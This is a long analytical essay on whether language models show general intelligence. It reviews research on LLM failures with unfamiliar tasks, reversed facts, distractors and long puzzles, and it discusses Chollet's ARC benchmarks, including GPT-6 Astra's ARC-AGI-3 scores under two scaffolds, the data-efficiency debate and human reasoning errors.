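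The researchers didn't test people, who would also make more mistakes in base 9 if rushed. They expect that people would get most of the sums right with enough time to think and revise. Reasoning models now have something like that extra time. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses the addition prompt with such models. In one response it reproduces, a model adds 66 and 50 in base 7, gets 146, and converts the numbers to base 10 to confirm the result. A single correct response doesn't establish an accuracy rate, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of all 11 tasks on a current frontier model.

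Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model will follow an unfamiliar rule. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained this way on questions whose rules contradicted known facts. The larger model, with about 7 billion weights, fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the one with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The models tended to use memorised facts instead of the rules in the prompt. Both are much smaller than Astra or GPT-5, so the results don't show how those models would do.

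In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave a broader explanation for results like these. They argued that the problem a system developed to solve shapes everything it does later, and that an LLM developed to predict the next word of internet text. An LLM should therefore do better when a task is common and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task is purely mechanical.

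For example, when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no special use, it answered 457.6. The correct answer is 490.2.

A simple cipher shifts every letter of a text by a fixed number of places. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," a fluent sentence with little connection to the encoded text.

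When asked to reverse a list of words, GPT-4 got 97% right when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one. This gap is harder to explain away than the base-9 result, because the steps are the same in both cases. In a 2024 follow-up on o1, the same group found large improvements, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But o1's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% when the hidden text was very unlikely to 92% when it was very likely. No comparable figures seem to exist for the newest models.

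### The five small kiwis

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 elementary-school arithmetic word problems. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) created a test called GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of these problems into templates and using a program to generate 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from one set of versions to the next.

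Some of that variation is chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score will typically vary by about 4 percentage points from set to set, since $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$. The strongest models also lost little accuracy. GPT-4o did almost as well with new numbers as with the old ones, which suggests it wasn't just remembering answers.

The more damaging test added a sentence that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In an example that The Yale Review reproduces, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The total is $44 + 58 + 88 = 190$, because the smaller kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Every model did worse with sentences like this, and the weakest lost about 65% of its accuracy. The reasoning model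 o1-preview lost the least, at 17.5%.

The Apple researchers thought that models were turning phrases into operations without understanding them. In ordinary word problems, "but 5 of them" often comes before a subtraction. The models may instead have inferred, as many pupils would, that the examiner mentioned the small kiwis for a reason. The paper had no human comparison that could distinguish between the two explanations.

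Later work suggests that distraction became rarer but didn't go away. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant remarks to mathematics problems, such as the fact that cats sleep most of their lives. The remarks could roughly triple the error rate of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, though it made few errors to begin with. Astra doesn't seem to have a published result on the Apple problems.

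### Facts learned in one direction

All of these problems put the necessary information in the prompt. Models show a different weakness when they have to reason from facts stored in their weights. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Some facts gave the name first and others the description, and each came in 30 wordings.

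Given a description, GPT-3 produced the right name 96.7% of the time if the description had come before the name in training. If the name had come first, it almost never did, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same set. Changing the model's size or adding more data didn't help.

GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Berglund and colleagues then took the resulting 1,573 pairs and asked for the parent's famous child. GPT-4 succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten tries at each question. They warn that this second result may understate GPT-4's ability, because OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals.

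The models can make the inference when the fact is in the prompt. If the prompt says that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, GPT-4 can easily name her son. So the failure concerns how training stores facts. Since an LLM learns to predict later words from earlier ones, a sentence that names Cruise first trains it to get from Cruise to Pfeiffer, but not the reverse.

Several studies support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80% of reversed questions right, while Meta's Llama got none. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that the two directions became almost equally easy when the training data included both orders, and that the models had learned inverse relations. But a model that answers in both directions may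 still store them as separate entries rather than one unified fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found signs of this inside models with modified training.

Newer models have a much smaller gap on facts about the real world. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse about facts it had evidently stored. With reasoning, the 9-point gap shrank to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but can't always retrieve it, and compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue.

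A fact in Wikipedia has probably appeared online in both orders, so these results aren't a rerun of the original experiment. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on the original invented celebrities. With ordinary training, it still failed on the reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to search its memory before answering. In one successful attempt to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist and many others, and rejected each one because the description didn't match. This works because the model learned to go from a name to its description. The training improved accuracy, but Chaudhry and colleagues found that accuracy stayed well below what the same model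 achieved with all the facts in its context window.

People also find some things harder to recall in reverse, such as the alphabet. But if you learn that Daphne Barrington directed a film, you can normally say who directed it, so language models still seem to learn differently from people in this respect.

### Long multiplications and tall towers

Multiplication is a good test of compositional generalisation because the parts are easy. To multiply two three-digit numbers on paper, you need nine products of single digits and some addition with carrying. Nouha Dziri and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 got only 59% of such problems right, and almost none with two four-digit numbers. After they trained GPT-3 on a very large number of smaller multiplications, it was nearly perfect on problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones.

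Dziri and colleagues represented each calculation as a graph in which steps feed into later ones. The models often got individual steps right but couldn't combine them, and they did best when parts of the graph matched calculations from training. The researchers concluded that the models were matching fragments of familiar calculations rather than applying the general method.

That conclusion described the models of 2023 well. In September 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that o1 could multiply numbers of up to nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. The tests were informal, but the improvement is too large to doubt. o1 also failed on larger numbers, so reasoning had raised the limit but not removed it. A model that can run code doesn't face this limit, because it can multiply the numbers with a program.

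In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which they gave reasoning models four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

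The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Compared with the same company's model without reasoning, they had little or no advantage on easy puzzles but a large one on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy collapsed to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Even putting a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse.

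In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen argued that the test itself caused much of the failure. The models had to list every move, and the longest lists wouldn't fit in their replies. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote it correctly. He also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three had no solution, yet the researchers counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen credited Claude as a co-author, and he later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

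Both main objections are sound, but the length limit explains only part of the collapse. At roughly ten tokens per move, a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would need over 300,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 that Claude could write. Ten disks would need only about 10,000, yet accuracy had already fallen steeply at that size, so something other than the limit caused that drop. Asking for a program also tests a different ability from writing out every move, since a person can know the method and still lose track after 200 moves.

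In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When the river crossings were solvable, reasoning models easily handled more than 100 pairs of travellers, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. A chain of separate calls has since completed a version with more than a million moves, though this doesn't show that a model could do so in one call.

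In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 500 competition mathematics problems into 250 pairs of unrelated problems and asked eight open reasoning models to solve both problems in a pair in one reply. On average, the models got both right only 8.2% of the time on the first try. With many tries at each pair, usually 128, they got both right at least once for 33.3% of pairs.

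Models like these usually solve more than 80% of such problems one at a time. If solving one problem had no effect on the other, they should have solved both in at least $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of cases. But the two answers had to share a limit of 10,240 tokens, and the prompts left out the formatting that the models expect. Both probably lowered the score considerably. The 8.2% score is therefore weak evidence that the models can't combine problems, and testing whether they can would require a rerun with a generous token limit.

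### Chain of thought outside the training distribution

Critics can't prove that a problem is out-of-distribution for a commercial model. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University (2025) avoided this difficulty by training small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The models learned to transform short strings of letters and to write out the intermediate steps. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places further along in the alphabet, and another moved the letters around in the string.

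The researchers then changed the task, the length of the strings or the format of the prompt. The models were essentially perfect on strings like those in training, but their accuracy could drop to almost zero when a test required a new combination of the operations. Sometimes a model wrote sensible-looking steps and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. A little extra training on the new kind of problem fixed the failure, which suggests that the models had learned particular cases rather than a general method.

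Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, says this vindicates what he has said for nearly 30 years. He quotes the paper's description of chain-of-thought reasoning as "a brittle mirage that vanishes when it is pushed beyond training distributions". He also says the team showed the same was true "even in the latest, greatest models", which overstates the result. The main experiments used small networks that were trained only on letter puzzles and had the design of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

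The experiment shows that a model can produce fluent intermediate steps without having learned the rule behind them, but it can't show that this happens in a frontier model. A frontier model has seen so many kinds of problem that a new one may resemble several of them, and reinforcement learning rewards it for steps that lead to right answers. There is no newer score to compare because the experiment was designed to control the training data, and anyone who repeated it on Astra would lose that control.

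### Whether models have an internal model of the world

A general method often depends on knowing how things are arranged. Someone with a mental map of a city can find a way around a closed street, while someone who has only memorised a route can't. Researchers call such an internal map a world model, whether it represents a city, a chessboard or the laws of physics. Ilya Sutskever has said that a network learns a world model when it learns to predict text accurately. According to The Yale Review, Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in 2022 that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence.

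The best early evidence for Sutskever's side came from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on lists of legal moves without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The researchers could still work out the position of the pieces from the activity inside the network. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, so it was using its internal representation of the board to make predictions.

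Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) found a less reliable map in a network trained on New York taxi routes. The network's directions were almost always valid, but the street map implied by its answers included physically impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, which would barely affect a driver with an accurate map, the network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network could get from orbits to Newton's laws. Johannes Kepler could describe the paths of the planets accurately before anyone knew what caused them. Newton's explanation was a force between every two bodies,

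$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already represented Newton's law should have learned this easily.

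The network predicted the gravitational force poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions, and the result made no physical sense. A different sample of solar systems produced a different formula. They concluded that the network had learned shortcuts for predicting orbits, without the mechanics behind them. They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a version of the task in the prompt, with some of the forces supplied. These models' training text certainly covered gravity, but they didn't recover Newton's law from the data either.

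The result for the orbit network is less surprising than it sounds, because the network could predict the next position from earlier ones without representing force. The experiment shows that excellent predictions don't guarantee a correct underlying model, so Sutskever's claim doesn't follow from accuracy alone. The result for the three LLMs is more relevant to ChatGPT, because their training had included the right formula many times and they still failed to identify a situation that called for it.

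Marcus reports that the computer scientist Mathieu Acher found GPT-5 still struggling to follow the rules of chess in August 2025, although its training data must have included them many times. Together with the Othello result, this suggests that networks can build an accurate internal model of a small world but don't always do so, and that their ability to state the rules doesn't show that they have.

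### Which failures have lasted

Later tests cover only some of the original failures, and most of them stop in 2025 or use models from that year.

| Failure | Later evidence | State |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two three- or four-digit numbers | o1 coped with up to nine digits each | Vanished at that size |
| River crossings with six or more pairs | Some puzzles were impossible; models solved larger ones that weren't | Partly a fault in the test |
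| Recalling well-known facts in reverse | GPT-5's gap was 9 points, or 2 with reasoning | Shrank |
| Mechanical tasks with unlikely answers | o1 improved, but still did better with likely text | Shrank |
| Irrelevant sentences in word problems | Reasoning models lost less accuracy, but still lost some | Shrank |
| Reversing facts learned in further training | Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed unless trained to search its memory | Persists |
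| Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks in one call | Reasoning models still had trouble in July 2025 | Persisted when last tested |
| The 11 tasks with altered rules | No full rerun on a frontier model | Unknown |
| Inferring Newton's law from orbits | No known rerun on the newest LLMs | Unknown |

The failures that faded most were on problems where the prompt contained everything the model needed and the model had to work through the steps carefully, which is what training for reasoning targets. The clearest failure to persist is in using knowledge that further training has put into the weights. Even the successful workaround for that failure consists of writing the knowledge out and checking it piece by piece. The Tower of Hanoi doesn't fit this pattern, because its rules are in the prompt and a model can still lose track of where it is in the solution.

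## Learning in unfamiliar situations

Most of the altered problems tested whether a model could still use a skill when the conditions changed. Acquiring a new skill is harder. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills, and that the skills themselves are only the product of intelligence.

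### Why a skilled system can be unintelligent

Chollet accepts that chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess. A strong player must have learned it with general abilities that would help her learn other things too. A chess program can play as well without those abilities, because engineers can write their own knowledge into it or train it on so many games that little in a new one is unfamiliar. Even a program that only looks up the closest match in a table of game situations and good responses could master a video game if the table had enough entries.

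One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

Slightly simplified, Chollet's formula for the intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is

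$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right].$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the skill required and $\omega_T$ is the value of reaching it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that skill, and $p_C$ is its probability. $P$ is the share of the solution present in the system at the start, and $E$ is the relevant new information it receives during training. $GD$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that neither the starting system nor the simplest rule that fits the training can supply. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly.

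If engineers build a complete chess strategy into a program, the program has nothing left to work out, so its $GD$ and its score for chess are both zero, however well it plays. The formula also penalises slow learners. If one system learns enough from ten lessons and another needs a hundred of the same lessons, all hundred count as experience for the second.

Chollet doesn't claim that this is the only correct definition. It fits some ordinary usage, since the people who tend to be called gifted are fast learners rather than "walking encyclopedias", as *On the universal definition of intelligence* points out. But the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning captures the whole intuitive idea of intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) gives a good reason for that doubt, because a system that has stopped learning can still have some intelligence.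 An experienced doctor who could no longer form new memories, for example, might still diagnose a difficult case. Efficient learning therefore seems to be one part of intelligence, but AGI could hardly do without it, because no training can cover every task a person might face.

### The first two ARC tests

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One of Chollet's puzzles, cut down here to a single row, has a red object (R) and a blue one (B):

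| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Second example | · R · B · | · · R B · |
| Test | B · · · R | ? |

"Move red three squares to the right" fits the first example but not the second. "Move red to the right until it touches blue" and "move red towards blue until they touch" both fit the two examples. The test separates these two rules because red starts to the right of blue. Most people would answer B R · · ·, because they see red as an object moving towards blue, so its direction depends on where blue is. A solver that used the rule "move red to the right until it touches blue" would fail.

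Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only knowledge that people have from birth or soon after, such as the ideas of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and the solver must get every square right. Three people with high IQs tried the original puzzles separately, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them. People take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

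The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It still uses grid puzzles, but solving them requires applying several rules at once or in sequence, and people need about five minutes per puzzle on average. More than 400 untrained participants helped confirm that people could solve every puzzle.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts how larger language models continued to score poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly adjusts a network's weights on each puzzle's own examples. OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% that December by reasoning at length. On ARC-AGI-2, a team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with 24%. Frontier reasoning models have since made large gains, and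 some of the best scores came from chains built for the test.

The foundation suspects that part of the gain came from practice. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the colours that the numbers in ARC files stand for, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. This strongly suggests that ARC puzzles were in its training data. It doesn't show that Gemini had seen the private puzzles, but practice on similar ones may have been enough. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions by computer and train on the successful reasoning. Chollet's formula would count that training as prior knowledge, but test scores aren't adjusted for it.

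### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed puzzles of earlier versions with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player this or how to win. She has to try things, notice what changes and guess the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what she learned in earlier ones.

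The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, the foundation takes roughly the median count, $h$, among the people who completed it on their first encounter with the game. If an AI takes $a$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

This version of the formula comes from *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring software. The formula printed in the foundation's paper caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a score of 132%, though the paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

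The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not be able to. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

| Date | Model | Official ARC-AGI-3 score, standard scaffold |
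|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 0.1% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The foundation's early trials suggested that the low scores in March didn't come from trouble reading the grids. Researchers wrote a scaffold, or harness (the ordinary software around a model), for a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. So the model could read the grid well enough to play when people supplied a suitable strategy, but the strategy didn't transfer. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception matters more than planning in these games. Both explanations could be right for different games.

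OpenAI found another cause in July. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

### Astra's two scores

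Astra's September results on the private games showed the same effect. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with another scaffold, the Provider Adapter, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

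Those are the best results from each scaffold, at slightly different reasoning settings. At the same maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 98.6% with the adapter. It still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to none, while its score with the standard scaffold fell as low as 17.5%, at the low setting. So what the scaffold preserved mattered far more than how much Astra reasoned before each move. The adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

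Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW later corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's figure came from the standard scaffold, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The adapter is a fair aid because it contains no strategy for the games. The foundation had said that a future AGI shouldn't need help designed for a particular task, but the adapter preserves a model's reasoning, which is useful for almost any long task. ARC Prize now reports scores with and without the adapter. It makes sense to use the standard score to compare models from different companies and the adapter score to judge what Astra can do in practice.

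In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Chollet's colleagues found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. They had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. If OpenAI's estimate for human testers is roughly right, even Astra's lower score is probably better than the average person's, since the private games are harder than the public ones.

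The scoring counts actions but ignores how much a model reasons between them, which adds to the cost of a run. If the bill for the adapter run covers one attempt at each of the 55 games, the run cost about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for human testers.

The foundation does not regard the result as proof of AGI, and said at launch that it wouldn't. The games always respond to the same action in the same way, and each has a fixed goal. Someone starting a business or looking after a sick relative has to deal with people who change their minds, problems with no clear endpoint, and mistakes that can't be undone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that Chollet's approach may define AGI so narrowly around one class of puzzle that the tests measure aptitude for that class. Chollet conceded in 2019 that he hadn't shown that ARC scores predict success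 at anything else. He also warned that his hopes might prove as mistaken as the old belief that a chess champion would need general intelligence.

Practice is harder to rule out. Astra's training data run to the end of April 2026, after the 25 public games came out. The private games differ from the public ones by design, so Astra can't have succeeded on them by memorising the public games. But outsiders can't check whether OpenAI also trained it on thousands of similar games. The action count measures only Astra's experience during each game, while Chollet's definition requires counting its earlier experience too.

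### How much data a learner needs

Joscha Bach's objection is about prior training. He argues that a truly intelligent system would outlearn people after far less reading, whereas today's models have read vastly more than any person.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, estimates that a person meets about 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The models therefore get somewhere between 50,000 and a million times as much text. He adds that they still need more data after pre-training. Developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single office skill. In reinforcement learning, a model can attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student may do a textbook exercise once or twice.

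A common reply is that bigger models need less data. In the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, known as Chinchilla, a model's loss is

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Patel points out that the size and data terms simply add up. If a developer divides a computing budget in the best way between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. That allows it to use $1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$ times less data, which is tiny compared with a gap of at least 50,000. The calculation assumes that the law holds far beyond the models behind it, but it does make it unlikely that size alone will close the gap.

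Others reply that the comparison is unfair to the machines. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post, argues that a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. The post describes a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and other objects no longer looked like what they were. Players needed more than twenty minutes to finish this version, compared with under two for the original. Much of a person's speed in a new situation therefore comes from knowledge she already has.

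Evolution also contributed something, but Patel doubts that it supplied the equivalent of pre-training, because the human genome holds about three gigabytes, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. What children see and hear doesn't seem to supply the missing data either, because people who are born deaf or blind aren't less intelligent.

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, replied to the post with a fairer version of the comparison. He imagined giving a general learning program the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with unlimited books and videos, and then thirty hours in a car. He argued that no existing program would then drive competently, because otherwise someone would have built self-driving cars that way. The post's author answered that a much larger version of an existing method had a 60% chance of learning to do so with about two years of varied driving. But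 the author also agreed that some ideas are still missing, so the gap is real even though the raw figures exaggerate it.

Chen and colleagues argue that slow learning doesn't matter, using the example of a chess master who took ten years to learn but plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true for chess, but both masters might next have to learn Go, and then accounting. If the first is still ten times slower, he will be much worse at the many cognitive tasks that require learning something new. A definition of general intelligence that covers almost all the tasks people can do has to include these.

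The example also leaves out the possibility that the slow master may have spent part of those ten years getting better at learning, so that he now picks up Go as fast as anyone. This possibility helps Chen and colleagues, because his current learning speed is what matters. Astra looks a little like this master, because after an enormous amount of training it can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people. This weakens Bach's objection, at least for small games whose rules fit in the context window, but it doesn't show that Astra could learn a profession with only as much practice as a human needs.

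### Notes instead of new weights

A profession takes years to learn, but a model's weights normally stay the same during use. In his June 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, Patel argued that this was a major obstacle. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. A model loses such gains when the session ends.

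The usual remedy is to write better instructions, which Patel compared to teaching the saxophone by giving each student only one attempt. As soon as a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends him away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play the piece without having practiced. Patel doubted that anyone would learn to play this way, because the notes leave out so much of the skill.

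Greg Brockman considers it a detail whether a model's memory sits in its weights or in a scratchpad. His view assumes that notes can preserve what matters. A model with a context window of a million tokens can also keep a great deal of information without summarising it.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are a fairly direct test of this disagreement. With the standard scaffold, the model starts each move with notes from the previous move but without its earlier reasoning, like a new saxophone student who has only the last student's notes. Astra's notes were unusually good. It invented a compact shorthand for object positions, the rules it had worked out and its planned moves. One entry recorded the turn number, its coordinates, that it was carrying nothing and that it was facing west. With these notes it scored 62.7%, far above earlier OpenAI models but far below its own score when it kept its reasoning.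 So Patel was right that written notes lose something important.

But Astra's weights didn't change in the adapter either, and there it got almost everything right. It needed only a fuller record of its own thinking to master these games. The contrast between the adapter and the standard scaffold may also make notes look worse than they are. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the standard scaffold puts them in an unfamiliar position. A model with more practice at relying on notes might lose less performance in that scaffold.

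Changing a model's weights isn't always better than putting new information in its context window. Test-time training helped with ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. But in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment with invented celebrities, the model used facts less well after further training on them than when they were in its context window. Developers would need a method that adds new knowledge to the weights so that the model can use it flexibly.

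Most of the games also take a person only a few minutes, and the designers made each one different from the rest, so the test can't show whether a model improves over months of related work. One commenter on the LessWrong post expects language models to become AGI even without a breakthrough in learning, though a "hobbled" kind of AGI that acquires deep skills slowly. A better test of Patel's claim would be to give a new employee and a model with notes the same unfamiliar job for several months and compare how much each improves.

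## What failures and successes show about generality

Critics of the claim that language models are generally intelligent usually argue from failures, such as a model losing track of the Tower of Hanoi. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models fail at some task X.
2. A generally intelligent system would not fail at X.
3. So language models are not generally intelligent.

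If a language model fails at some task X, and a general intelligence would not fail at X, then the model is not a general intelligence. Experiments can establish that the model fails. Critics rarely defend the premise that a general intelligence would not, and it is false for many choices of X because people fail at them too.

### Human mistakes

In a well-known experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, but every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so

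$$P(\text{teller and feminist}) \le P(\text{teller}).$$

Illusions are even harder to overcome. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even after you have measured them. GPT-4 scored 59% on multiplying three-digit numbers, which is probably better than most adults would do without paper.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used cases like these to argue against Gary Marcus in 2022. He asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had put to GPT-3. She got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. One child is too small a sample for a precise comparison, but nobody thinks a five-year-old lacks some essential part of a mind.

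Alexander also quotes the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. Alexander thinks people learn abstract reasoning of this sort from their culture. But the man may have understood the question and refused to vouch for something on a stranger's word, since he added that he could believe an old man who had seen a white bear there. Either way, a man with general intelligence failed a syllogism, the kind of problem Pei Wang used to show that ChatGPT didn't really reason.

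The second premise, that a generally intelligent system would not fail at X, therefore needs the qualification "if it had a fair chance". Most adults can do the multiplication with paper and enough time.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists call what a system knows its competence and what it does its performance. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", but an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines.

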